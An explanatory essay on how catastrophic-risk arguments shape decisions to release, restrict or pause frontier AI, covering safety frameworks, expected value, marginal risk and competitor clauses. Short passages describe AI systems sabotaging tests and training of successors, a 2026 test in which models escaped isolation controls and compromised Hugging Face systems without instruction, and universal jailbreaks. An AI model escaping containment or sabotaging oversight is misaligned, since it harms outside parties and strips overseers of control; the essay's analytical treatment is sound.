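# Catastrophic-Risk Arguments in Decisions to Release, Restrict or Pause AI Systems

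## What these arguments claim and who uses them

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra had reached the top level of cyberattack ability in the company's safety rules. OpenAI paused the internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements. The announcement, *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), does not report an attack by Astra or estimate how likely one was.

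A catastrophic-risk argument is a case for or against releasing, restricting or pausing an AI system that rests on harm of this sort: very large, uncertain, and mostly without precedent. Such arguments mainly concern frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. In its usual form the argument runs roughly like this:

1. Releasing the system, or continuing to develop it, could lead to harm on the scale of mass deaths, very large economic damage or lasting loss of human control.
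2. The probability of that harm is not negligible.
3. Holding the system back would lower the probability by enough to justify the cost.
4. Therefore the developer should hold the system back.

People who make the argument tend to emphasize how severe the harm would be and leave unstated their premise about what holding back would achieve. That is unfortunate, because a particular delay may do nothing to prevent even a terrible and likely harm.

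Three kinds of harm come up most often. A model could help people without specialist training make a known biological weapon, or help a trained team design a new one. A model could find and exploit unknown flaws in the software of military or industrial systems, either for an attacker or on its own. And people could lose control of AI systems that act against their operators' intentions, for example by sabotaging the tests and training of their successors. Developers set different thresholds for severity. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines "severe harm" as an outcome that kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or causes economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reserves "catastrophic risk" for larger harms, such as threats to human existence or the destabilisation of global systems.

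### The mirror form

The same steps lead to the opposite conclusion if the argument above is applied to delaying a system instead of releasing it. Delay could also be a catastrophe, because people might die of diseases that a more capable system would have helped to cure, or a rival state might build the system first and use it. The probability of this is not negligible either, so the developer should go ahead with the release.

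The same people often hold both views. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (November 2026), co-founders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called it "imperative to continue building smarter AI", citing national security and treatments for disease. They also argued for limits on how capable superintelligence (AI well beyond human ability) becomes relative to people. They based both conclusions on one belief, that people should stay in control of the future.

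Developers can also argue that a pause would make AI less safe. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused to put safeguards in place while others carried on without them, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful ones would lose their chance to do safety research. Anthropic grants that this has not yet happened. The claim is a forecast of competitors' behavior, and it needs evidence as much as a forecast about pathogens does.

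In cybersecurity, a model's greater skill at finding unknown flaws in well-protected software can strengthen the case for both haste and restraint. Defenders could use the model to find the flaws first, and attackers could use it to break in. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* (October 2026) describes a "defender's window", a brief period in which AI may favour defenders, and urges governments to get advanced models to them before it closes.

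So the form of the argument cannot settle a decision by itself. Anyone who thinks a non-negligible probability of severe harm is always reason enough to act would have to both delay the system's release and speed it up. Choosing between the two requires knowing how large each harm is, how likely it is, and how much the proposed action changes it.

### Expected value

The standard way to combine sizes and probabilities is to calculate the expected value, by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding up the results. Suppose a project carries a 1% chance of losing 1,000 units, which might be lives or millions of dollars, and that giving up 5 units for certain would remove the danger. The expected loss from going ahead is 0.01 × 1,000 = 10 units, so giving up 5 is worthwhile, even though in 99 cases out of 100 nothing would have gone wrong and the sacrifice will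 look like a waste afterwards.

The result depends on the probability of the loss and on how much the precaution reduces it. If the probability is 0.2% instead of 1%, the expected loss is 2, and the precaution costs more than it saves. The two options are equal at 0.5%. If the precaution costs 5 but only lowers the probability from 1% to 0.6%, it saves 4 in expectation and is no longer worthwhile.

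The mirror form of the argument adds a risk of disaster to holding back. Suppose that holding back brings the certain loss of 5 and also a 0.5% chance of losing 2,000, because a rival might gain a decisive lead. Holding back now has an expected loss of 5 + 10 = 15, compared with 10 for going ahead, so the calculation favors going ahead even though the original danger hasn't changed. A calculation that weighs a small probability of disaster on one side against only a fixed, modest loss on the other should therefore arouse some suspicion, whichever side the disaster is on.

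### The options

Public argument often treats the choice as one between releasing a model and stopping. Developers have more options than that.

*Releasing* a model means making it available to the public. Usually the developer runs the model on its own computers and sells access, which it can later withdraw. It can instead publish the model's weights, which are the numbers produced by training. Anyone with suitable hardware can then download the weights and run the model, and no one can recall the copies.

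*Restricted release* gives only selected users access to a model or to its most dangerous abilities. OpenAI chose this for Astra. Its *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a plan to offer the model generally but limit advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers, then give more defenders access later.

*Withholding* a model keeps it from everyone outside the company but still allows *internal use*, in which the developer's own staff work with the model, for instance to write code or do research. Internal use has its own risks. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company gave some staff a model trained for very long tasks, saw new kinds of failure that its pre-deployment tests had missed, and paused access.

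A *pause* temporarily stops training, testing or deployment, with or without a stated condition for resuming. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) reported a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the company's latest models intended for deployment. Reinforcement learning is the stage of training that rewards a model for successful behaviour. The company kept its largest planned run on hold for longer, until smaller runs had produced more evidence that the models behaved as intended.

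Which option makes sense depends on how harm would occur. Withholding a model keeps it from malicious customers, but does little about a model that breaks out of a test environment inside the company. The frameworks partly reflect this. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which covers Google DeepMind's models, requires deployment safeguards only before external deployment when the concern is that outsiders could misuse a model's dangerous abilities. It extends the requirement to high-risk internal deployment when the concern is that a model can do AI research itself. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) also separates research, internal deployment and external deployment, with different protections for each.

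### Who decides, and by what rules

Developers make most decisions to release, restrict or pause AI systems, under policies they wrote themselves. These policies, called safety frameworks, link dangerous capabilities to required safeguards. Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and OpenAI followed with its Preparedness Framework that December. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, later listed twelve developers with such policies, including Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI.

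The frameworks differ in detail but work in the same basic way. The developer first describes how a model could contribute to severe harm, then identifies what the model would have to be able to do to make that harm possible. This sets a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability that triggers safeguards or restrictions. The developer tests its models against the threshold, and if a model reaches it, the corresponding safeguards must be in place before the developer proceeds.

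OpenAI's biological and chemical thresholds illustrate this. A model reaches the High level if it gives people with only basic technical training meaningfully more help in creating a known biological or chemical threat than the tools available in 2021 did. OpenAI must then protect the model against theft, and must have safeguards against misuse before it releases the model outside the company. A model reaches the next level, Critical, if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can carry out the whole process of making a biological threat without human help. The safeguards must then cover development as well as release, and OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified what safeguards would be adequate.

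OpenAI treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do, since users may later find better ways to draw out its abilities. Poor performance on a test is therefore weak evidence that a model is safe. Some developers respond to this uncertainty with a "cannot rule out" rule, treating a model as past a threshold when tests fail to show that it is below it. OpenAI applied this reasoning to Astra in August. Google addresses the same problem with alert thresholds, which are meant to show that a model may reach a critical level before the next full assessment. Google also concedes that its assessments will often be partly subjective.

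Developers who set thresholds decide which abilities require which safeguards before a finished product is waiting for release, so they don't have to calculate an expected value for each model. But they still weigh gains against losses elsewhere. Anthropic's earlier policy committed the company to reducing the risk from its own models to acceptable levels whatever its competitors did. The current version separates the measures Anthropic plans to take regardless of what others do from those it recommends for the whole industry, and Anthropic does not commit to carrying out the recommendations on its own. The policy now also requires Risk Reports, in which Anthropic must explain whether its models' benefits to the world justify the risks.

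The other frameworks also take competitors into account, so these rules for caution already include part of the mirror form. OpenAI may relax its safeguards if another developer releases a comparably dangerous model without similar protections, but only if doing so does not meaningfully raise the overall risk, OpenAI discloses the change publicly, and its safeguards remain stricter than the competitor's. Google considers what other public models can already do when it judges misuse risk.

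At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations under these rules, the company's leadership accepts or rejects them, and a committee of the board oversees the decisions. The people who decide whether a model is safe enough to sell therefore work for the company that sells it. Companies can also go beyond their own rules or rewrite them. Anthropic (2026) clarified in April that it remains free to pause development even where its policy does not require it. By late September 2026, OpenAI was arguing in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, and was drafting a framework to that effect.

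Governments also make these decisions. Legislatures set general duties in advance, as in California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's AI Act. OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework in May to explain how its practices fit those requirements. Executive agencies deal with particular models. They can test a model before release, as OpenAI planned for Astra, and restrict it where the law allows.

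### Why ordinary risk statistics do not serve

A motor insurer can estimate the probability of a crash from records of millions of journeys and accidents. Nobody can do this for AI catastrophes, partly because the criteria in the frameworks pick out harms that, almost by definition, have no accident record. OpenAI tracks a capability most closely only if the harm in question is "net new", meaning that no one could have caused it in that way with the tools of 2021. Its Critical level is for threats with "no ready precedent".

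A record of releases without a catastrophe provides limited reassurance. If developers had released 100 frontier models, each with an independent 3% chance of causing a catastrophe, there would still be about a 5% chance that none occurred (0.97^100 ≈ 0.05). The record would therefore be weak evidence against a 3% risk per release, which is enormous if the harm is mass death. This calculation also assumes that the models were alike, but each generation is more capable than the one before, and the safety of weaker models is a poor guide to the safety of the next.

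Irreversibility makes matters worse because engineers usually improve safety by studying failures and changing the design, which requires another attempt. OpenAI gives special attention to harms that are felt at once or that no feasible measure could repair, and engineers cannot learn from those in time to prevent the damage. Irreversibility also weakens a common reason for trusting expected value. An insurer can rely on averages because gains on some policies offset losses on others, but a society that suffers a permanent catastrophe has no later rounds in which to make up the loss. Expected value has other defences that do not depend on repetition.

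Finally, the risk falls largely on people who did not choose it. A patient who agrees to a dangerous operation also stands to benefit from it, whereas an AI developer collects the revenue from a release while most of the harm would fall on outsiders. In a small example from 2026, OpenAI ran models with reduced safeguards during internal cybersecurity tests, and they got past the controls meant to isolate them and compromised systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. No one had instructed the models to attack Hugging Face, and the company had no say in whether the tests went ahead. A pause could also harm people who did not agree to it, such as patients who die waiting for a treatment it delays.

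## Stating the choice: the options, the harm and the baseline

People have to decide which options to compare before they can usefully estimate probabilities, and that decision often determines which option looks best. Suppose a developer compares publishing a model's weights with shelving the model. Publishing would bring benefits worth 100 and an expected harm of 60, for a net value of 40. Shelving would bring neither benefits nor harm, so publishing looks better. But the developer could also sell access to vetted customers, which would keep 80 of the benefits and cut the expected harm to 10. That option has a net value of 70, so it is better than publishing, even though the estimates for publishing and shelving haven't changed.

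### Which options are on the list

The options people leave out tend to be the middle ones: restricted release, internal use only, and delay for a stated purpose. Delay is the hardest of these to state properly. It needs a task and a way of telling when the task is done, as in "Wait three months while the security team repairs the filter that testers got past, then test again." "Wait until the model is safe" isn't yet an option, because nobody can estimate its benefits or drawbacks. Whoever proposes a delay should also be able to say roughly what competitors would do in the meantime.

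The length of a pause also matters. Holden Karnofsky led the drafting of Anthropic's current safety framework. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky (2026) saw no plausible way to protect model weights from state-backed hackers within about two years except a pause, potentially of years, or security so strict that it would have a similar effect. Someone could reasonably reject a pause that long and still favour the three months.

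The list should also contain only actions the decision-maker can take. A company can pause alone or offer to pause if named competitors do the same, but it cannot make all developers pause. People who argue that a lone pause would be useless often forget the conditional offer.

### The harm, its route and its victims

Saying that a model "could be catastrophic" doesn't help anyone choose among the options, because each option blocks some routes to harm and leaves others open. Anthropic gives an example in the changelog of its current policy, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). In May 2025, the company decided that its security standard at the time did not have to protect against sophisticated insiders. The weapons threat it was considering involved large numbers of people using an unguarded model, which was more likely to result from a universal jailbreak (a trick that reliably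 gets past a model's safeguards) than from theft of the weights. For automated AI research, Anthropic mainly feared that AI systems would sabotage work inside the company. Stronger security for the weights would do little to prevent jailbreaks or this kind of sabotage.

A precise account of the route to harm also shows testers what to test. In February 2026, Anthropic's threshold for new biological and chemical weapons covered models that could "significantly help" moderately resourced teams with expert backing. Since May, Anthropic has specified a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading programmes. A model crosses the threshold if such a team could use it to design and release a weapon that would otherwise require recruiting one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists.

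A statement of the harm should name the victims because they are easy to miss. Anthropic's category for misaligned systems concerns sabotage that irreversibly raises the odds of a later global catastrophe. Nobody is hurt when the sabotage happens, so an assessment that counts only immediate damage will find no harm.

### Absolute and marginal risk

A baseline is what would happen if the decision-maker did not act. Absolute risk is the total danger that people face. Marginal risk is the danger that a release adds to what would exist without it.

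Suppose five companies sell models that could each help someone make a biological weapon, and the chance of a catastrophic attack in a given year is 2.1%. If any one company withdrew its model, attackers would switch to the other four, and the chance would fall only to 2.0%. If all five withdrew, it would fall to 0.5%. Each company can truthfully report a marginal risk of 0.1 percentage points. The five models together add 1.6 points, but the reported marginal risks sum to only 0.5, which leaves 1.1 points that no company reports.

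So the right figure depends on who is deciding. A company that controls only its own model should expect to remove 0.1 points by withdrawing it, while a government that could restrict all five models should use 1.6 points.

The baseline also changes over time. If a competitor will release an equal model in six months, releasing now adds about six months of exposure rather than a permanent increase. If each release becomes part of the baseline for the next, risk can build up without any single release looking serious. Twenty releases that each raise the risk by 5% over the one before will multiply it by about 2.65 (1.05^20).

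A fixed baseline date prevents this. OpenAI compares its models with the tools of 2021, and for its threshold on new weapons, Anthropic suggests comparing with a world that has only the best AI models of 2023. But a comparison with a fixed date shows how dangerous a model is and little about what withholding it would achieve once similar models are widely available. Anyone making the argument should give the added risk relative to both the fixed date and the models already available.

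### The method for open-weight models

Marginal risk became a standard idea in the debate over open weights. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) proposed a sequence of steps for assessing it. The analyst first names the threat, then asks how much of it exists without open models and what defences already deal with it. The analyst then looks for evidence that open models add to the risk, and asks how easily people could defend against the added risk. The analyst also states the assumptions and uncertainties. Kapoor and colleagues found that much of the existing research on misuse had not compared the risk from open models with the risk that existed without them. For example, researchers might show that a model gives out dangerous information but not check whether a search engine does the same.

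The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration used the approach in July 2024, when it recommended monitoring open-weight models rather than restricting them. OpenAI used it in August 2025 before publishing the weights of its gpt-oss models. Its researchers trained the larger model to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology and cybersecurity. The trained model was weaker than OpenAI's closed model o3 and, in biology, perhaps slightly ahead of existing open models.

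The comparison with other open models is more informative than the one with closed models, because published weights will still be available to an attacker in two years. A closed model's developer can add safeguards or withdraw it, so its availability today is poor evidence that an attacker will be able to get the same help then.

### How Anthropic changed its baseline

In February 2026 Anthropic made marginal risk central to its framework for its own closed models. Its original 2023 policy defined AI Safety Levels, sets of safeguards for increasingly capable models, and committed Anthropic to pausing training or delaying deployment whenever its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), the last version before the change, still used an acceptable level of risk from Anthropic's own models as the baseline.

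Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) always let the company loosen its restrictions in some circumstances. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund on the blog of the AI governance research organisation GovAI, describes how those circumstances broadened. In 2023 Anthropic reserved the right to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for example if a clearly bad actor was scaling so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent. The second version allowed this if any developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic said that in this case it would also press the US government for regulation.

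On 24 February 2026, Anthropic dropped the unilateral promise. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) changed the baseline to the combined risk from all developers and turned the demanding safeguards into recommendations for the whole industry. These include protecting weights against much stronger attackers and making a "strong argument" that a model won't make catastrophe significantly more likely. Anthropic itself promised at least to maintain its existing protections against chemical and biological misuse. It also added a Frontier Safety Roadmap of public but non-binding goals, and Risk Reports every three to six months.

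As a check on the new baseline, Anthropic says it will acknowledge in its Risk Reports when a model poses significant risk in absolute terms, even if its marginal contribution is small. If industry-wide risk is high and the company relies partly on marginal risk to justify going ahead, it must compare its models and safeguards with competitors', explain how the comparison affected its decision, set out the benefits, and describe what it did to alert the public and encourage regulation. If the marginal argument plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the report.

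Anthropic gave several reasons for the change besides competition. Its thresholds had proved ambiguous. Models passed the quick biology tests, so the company could no longer argue strongly that risk was low, but the tests didn't show that it was high. The political climate had also turned against regulation. The research organisation RAND said that the strictest security standard in its report was "currently not possible".

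In May 2025 Anthropic activated stronger safeguards because it could no longer show that the risk was low. More than nine months later, after a large randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. Karnofsky concludes that a company that paused as soon as it could not prove safety would do so long before it could convince anyone else of the danger. He expects that others would mostly see this as crying wolf. The old policy also gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so would have triggered very costly safeguards or a pause.

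These are good reasons to doubt that a fixed promise was wise, but weaker reasons to think a pause would never work, since that depends on predicting how others would react. Williams and Freund think a pause would have been a credible signal that could have spurred action, and that a report admitting unacceptable risk while justifying deployment won't have the same effect.

They nevertheless came to support the change after reacting negatively at first. They compare three courses: keep the promise and pause, keep it and invoke the exit, or drop it openly and add other measures. They prefer the last. But their own essay contains a better option, which is to drop the promise openly and replace it with more unconditional commitments, such as minimum spending on safety goals or board approval above a certain capability level. These would have been a relatively small burden on Anthropic.

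The writer Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, accepts that it was better for Anthropic to abandon its commitments openly than to break them quietly later, but he still counts this as a broken promise because people relied on them. Some people did expect the commitments to make pauses more likely, and *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* supported the early policies partly for that reason. Karnofsky replies that a voluntary pause was never a core goal, though he grants that Anthropic is responsible for the impression that it had bound itself.

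Mowshowitz's more important objection is that the baseline has changed. Under the second version, Anthropic could lower its safeguards when someone else had passed a threshold, or was about to, so its own added risk was small. Now it may pass the threshold first, when its added risk might be large. Williams and Freund likewise write that Anthropic used to start from strong safeguards, which it could relax if competitors had none, but now starts from weaker ones and strengthens them if competitors strengthen theirs or if it has a clear lead.

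### Competitor clauses

An appendix to the policy gives the details. If Anthropic has or will imminently have a highly capable model, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead. If there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk, Anthropic will delay until it matches them. If a competitor adopts a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to copy it but will not necessarily delay.

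This leaves out the case where several developers are close together and at least one is careless. Anthropic doesn't promise to delay in that case, although since April it has said that it "would strongly consider pausing" in cases the appendix doesn't cover. Doubt about competitors also removes the obligation to delay under the appendix, whereas doubt about a model leads to more caution under a "cannot rule out" rule.

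Anthropic still listed version 3.4, in force since 8 July, as its current policy on 2 December 2026. The revisions since February have given the Trust power to request outside reviews and approve the reviewers, and have twice changed the definition of "highly capable", on which the promises of delay depend. That definition also relies on a baseline. In February, Anthropic asked whether a model could compress two years of 2018–2024 progress into one. The definition is now met if Anthropic's models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if the pace of AI progress has doubled or will double, plausibly because of automated research, compared with the fastest pace sustained without significant help from AI. If AI development normally scales up ninefold in a year, doubling the pace means scaling up 81-fold in a year, because growth compounds.

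In July Anthropic added that steady progress doesn't count as acceleration, even if progress would be dramatically slower without AI tools. The acceleration would already have happened if the baseline were a world without those tools. Anthropic chose the observed trend as the baseline because it wants the threshold to mark the start of runaway self-improvement.

*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed in a securities filing on 10 November that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models rather than on current ones. Five days earlier, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) had agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. Crossing it doesn't by itself oblige Anthropic to delay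 anything, because that also depends on its competitors.

OpenAI's clause on relaxing its safeguards is closer to Anthropic's second version than to its third, because it starts from OpenAI's required safeguards and allows OpenAI to lower them only after a competitor's actual release. Its conditions are stricter than Anthropic's, but one of them requires only that the change not meaningfully raise the overall risk. Like other marginal tests, this considers only the risk that one developer's change adds. If every developer had such a clause, one careless release could allow all the others to relax their safeguards a little, and none of them would have to count the combined effect.

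### "If we do not build it, someone worse will"

AI developers have argued for years that if they don't build a technology, someone less careful will. The competitor clauses rest on this claim about the baseline. For the argument to hold, a competitor must be able to build a comparable system at about the same time, and must be more dangerous. The developer's own work must also not speed the competitor up so much that the added harm outweighs the benefit of the developer's greater care. People who use the argument usually defend the claim about the competitor's ability and say little about the other conditions.

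The argument can lead all developers to a bad result even when it is true for each of them. Suppose there is a 10% chance of catastrophe if five careful developers all build. If any one of them drops out, the chance rises to 11%, because the others carry on without its safety research. If all five stop, only slower outsiders remain, and the chance falls to 1%. Each developer can correctly say that its building lowers the risk by one percentage point, but if all five build for that reason, the risk stays at 10% when it could have been 1%.

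If the five cared only about the risk, and any one of them would raise it by restarting alone, each would need little more than assurance that the others had stopped. An agreement is harder to keep if each would profit from being the only one to continue, and it may achieve little if one of them would continue regardless. Anthropic calls the situation a collective action problem, but Karnofsky does not think of the race as a coordination problem or regard better coordination as a key goal of these policies.

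If the problem is one of collective action, a developer that uses the argument should be working hard for verification and binding rules, and Williams and Freund think Anthropic is doing less of this than its own reasoning calls for. If it isn't, offers to stop together won't help, and the argument depends on evidence that particular competitors would build the system anyway and do it worse. Mowshowitz worries that if such evidence isn't required, developers can point to competitors to excuse building any system, however risky. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (October 2026), Mowshowitz adds that a company can be better than the alternatives and still not be good enough.

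Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), replies in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that a careful developer can not only take the place of a worse one but also lead the others to improve, in what he calls a "Race to the Top". He asks new recruits who chose Anthropic for some responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down why, and reports that those companies almost always become more interested in the practice after hearing this a few times. OpenAI and Google DeepMind also adopted frameworks broadly similar to Anthropic's within months, which is public evidence of imitation.

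This shows that developers copy one another's policies. It is much less clear whether they would copy restraint that required real sacrifice, because writing a framework requires little by comparison. Imitation can also lower standards, and Williams and Freund fear that other companies will use Anthropic's retreat to justify their own. Amodei concedes that although the leader has the most influence, being ahead also speeds up the whole field. A careful leader lowers the total risk only if the improvement it brings reduces risk by more than the acceleration increases it, and Amodei estimates neither effect.

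Amodei also argues that the risk of disaster from AI depends on how developers train, test and safeguard their systems, rather than being fixed like the odds of a dice roll. The question is therefore how to build AI as well as whether to build it. He is right, and this is a good reason to list "build with these safeguards" and "build without them" as separate options, but it doesn't show that building is the right choice. A developer that could make a system safe but won't, because of competitive pressure, should base its decision on the risk of the system it will actually build. Its own precautions also determine only part of the risk when others are building AI too.

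### Private and social stakes

A company's gains and losses also differ from society's. Suppose a release would earn a developer $2 billion and give everyone else $4 billion in benefits, with a 0.1% chance of causing $10 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $10 billion, so society has an expected net loss of $4 billion. But a developer worth $100 billion can lose at most $100 billion, so its expected loss is $0.1 billion and its expected net gain is $1.9 billion.

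A developer might also hold a model back for too long. If the model would help researchers develop cheap vaccines, most of the benefit would go to patients whom the developer can't charge, while the developer would face the lawsuits if something went wrong.

People most often confuse a developer's losses with society's when they discuss delay. A developer that pauses may lose customers to a competitor. This is a real cost to the developer, but for society it is largely a transfer between companies, unless the competitor's system is worse or more dangerous. A developer that argues someone worse will build the system is therefore presenting its private loss as a public one. The claim may be true, but a company that stands to profit from it should have to support it with evidence about the competitor.

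Karnofsky wants policies that achieve the most risk reduction per unit of "business pain". He doesn't value business goals for their own sake, but argues that burdensome rules with small benefits provoke a backlash against safety in general. Business pain can be a very poor measure of what safety costs the public, because a safeguard that sends $1 billion of sales to an equally careful competitor hurts the company badly but costs everyone else almost nothing. It may still be a sensible measure of what a company will tolerate.

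## Calculating what release or delay is expected to gain and lose

A decision-maker who has settled the options and the baseline can compare releasing with waiting using very little algebra. Let B be the benefits of a system, L the loss if it leads to catastrophe, and p the probability of catastrophe if the developer releases it now. Releasing now is worth

B − pL.

If the developer waits instead, the delay costs C, and the probability of catastrophe afterwards is q. Delay is worth

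B − C − qL.

B appears in both expressions, so it drops out of the comparison. Delay is better if and only if

(p − q)L > C.

So what counts is the reduction in probability that the delay buys. The break-even reduction is C/L.

Suppose, purely for illustration, that a delay costs $5 billion. If the catastrophe would cost $1 trillion, the delay must cut its probability by more than 0.5 percentage points for its expected benefit to exceed its cost. If the catastrophe would cost $100 billion, the delay must cut the probability by more than 5 points.

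Delay is worthwhile if it reduces the expected loss by more than it costs, so a high probability of catastrophe does not justify waiting by itself. Suppose a catastrophe would cause a $1 trillion loss and delay would cost $5 billion. If delay lowers the probability of catastrophe from 20% to 19.8%, it reduces the expected loss by only $2 billion and is not worthwhile. For a system where delay lowers the probability from 1% to 0.2%, the reduction is $8 billion, which justifies waiting even though the initial risk is much lower.

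There may still be a good reason never to release the system with the 20% risk. Releasing it is better than shelving it only if its benefits, B, exceed the expected loss, pL, which is $200 billion here. People who argue for pauses sometimes confuse this comparison with the one between releasing now and releasing later. They show that a system's risks exceed its benefits, then recommend a six-month wait that might not reduce the risks.

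The probability q has to cover everything that could go wrong after a delay, including catastrophes that the delay makes more likely, for example by letting a careless competitor get ahead. If q is higher than p, waiting is the worse choice even if it has no other drawback. The formula takes both probabilities as given, and finding evidence for them is a separate and harder task.

### What a delay costs

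Suppose a model would bring society $20 billion a year in benefits for two years, until a better model replaces it. A three-month delay would lose only $5 billion of that $40 billion, because people would still get the benefits for the other 21 months. Opponents of a pause sometimes cite a technology's entire value as if all of it would be lost.

C is the loss to society rather than to the developer, and it can include more than the months lost to delay. Companies may invest less if they expect to have to hold products back, even if no restriction is ever imposed. Gans (2024) cites Galasso and Luo's finding that patenting of implants fell by 35% after a potential extension of product liability law.

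### The value of finding out

A delay can be worthwhile even if nobody fixes the model during it. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden flaw, and a flawed model has a 10% chance of causing a $1 trillion catastrophe. The model's benefits are $20 billion, so releasing it now has an expected value of $20 billion − 0.01 × $1,000 billion = $10 billion. A three-month test would cost $5 billion and detect the flaw four times out of five, but nobody would know how to repair the flaw.

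The test is still worth running. Releasing a flawed model has an expected value of 20 − 0.1 × 1,000 = −$80 billion, and there is an 8% chance that the test would find a flaw in the model and prevent its release. That makes the information worth 0.08 × 80 = $6.4 billion, which is more than the test costs.

This assumes that the developer would act on the result. If the developer would release the model whatever the test found, the test is worth nothing and the delay is a pure loss. So anyone who asks for time to test a model should say which result would stop the release. If the test also gave false alarms for one sound model in ten, there would be a 9% chance of shelving a sound model worth $20 billion. That would lower the value of the test by $1.8 billion, to $4.6 billion, and it would no longer be worth running.

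Developers can learn about a system from its use as well as by waiting. OpenAI discovered some failures of its model for very long tasks only after staff had begun to use it. Where developers learn more from use than from testing, a small, reversible release may be better than a delay.

### Keeping options open

New information about a model's risks is useful only if the developer can still act on it. Suppose there is a 5% chance that people will find a dangerous use for a model, which would then cause $100 billion of damage a year for ten years. A developer that sells access could withdraw the model after the first year, so the expected damage is 0.05 × $100 billion = $5 billion. A developer that has published the weights cannot withdraw them, so the expected damage is 0.05 × $1,000 billion = $50 billion. In this example, the ability to withdraw the model is worth $45 billion. Economists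 call this the option value.

Delay usually preserves options, because a developer that waits can still release the model next month. But delay can also eliminate options, because people who die waiting for a treatment can't take it later, and a careful developer that loses its lead may not get it back.

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models irreversibility for a whole economy. Each sector can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. If the new technology turns out to be disastrous, every sector using it suffers damage in proportion to how capable the technology has become, and some of those sectors cannot switch back. Nobody knows at the outset whether the disaster will happen, but each year without it makes it less likely.

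Acemoglu and Lensman then ask when a planner who wants to maximize expected output, net of damage, should let each sector switch. The answer is when the extra output the sector would gain today exceeds

μ × λ × η × (the loss from being stuck with the new technology after a disaster).

Here μ is the current probability that the technology is disastrous, λ is the yearly rate at which the disaster arrives if the technology is disastrous, and η is the chance that the sector can't switch back.

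The numerical example starts with a 20% probability, μ, that the new technology can cause a disaster. If it can, the disaster takes 20 years to arrive on average, and half of the sectors using the technology can't switch back to the old one. Damage ranges from one to five times a sector's output. The old technology grows by 2% a year. Full adoption of the new one should take about 40 years if it grows by 2.6% a year, and almost 60 if it grows by 3.8%. μ falls to about 8% after 20 years without a disaster and to about 3% after 40.

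A better technology should spread more slowly if the damage it could do is larger than its output. One reason is that a more capable technology does more damage if it goes wrong. Another is that with faster growth, more of the technology's value lies in the distant future, so a delay of a few years loses a smaller share of it. In sectors where the damage is smaller than the output, faster growth speeds up adoption.

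This supports restricting the use of AI more than it supports pausing research. In the model, the new technology keeps improving whether or not anyone uses it, so sectors that wait can adopt a better version later. A pause in training would stop that improvement too. Acemoglu and Lensman also assume that people learn about the danger at the same rate no matter how few sectors use the technology, though they grant that early experiments in a few sectors might be worthwhile if people learn from use. Each year without a disaster in the model is evidence about a single technology, whereas AI developers keep replacing their systems with more capable ones. Such years should therefore be less reassuring for AI, which is a reason to adopt it even more slowly.

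### Growth against the risk of extinction

Acemoglu and Lensman measure disasters in lost output. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, asks how large a risk of human extinction people should accept in return for faster growth. In Jones's first model, AI raises consumption by 10% for each year that people run it, but each year also brings a fixed chance that everyone dies. Jones considers chances of 1% and 2%, and describes both numbers as "completely made up". A year of life is worth about $250,000 to an average American, or roughly six times annual consumption. A 1% chance of extinction is then as bad as losing 6% of consumption, which is less than the 10% gain, so people should run the AI. At 2%, the loss is equivalent to 12% of consumption, and they should shut it down at once.

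How long people should run the AI at a risk of 1% a year depends on how quickly the benefit of extra wealth shrinks. As people get richer, a year of life becomes worth more relative to their annual consumption, and they should stop when it is worth ten times that consumption. If every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to well-being (logarithmic utility), they should stop after 40 years, when consumption has risen 55-fold and the total risk of extinction is about one in three. If each doubling adds only half as much as the one before, they should stop after four and a half years, with consumption 57% higher and a total risk of 4%.

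In a second model, people choose once between launching AI and never launching it. Launching carries a single risk of extinction. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year. The table gives the highest risk that people should accept for each of three possible benefits.

| How much each doubling of wealth adds to well-being | 10% growth | Infinite wealth at once | 10% growth and doubled life expectancy |
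|---|---|---|---|
| About the same as the last | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| Half as much as the last | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
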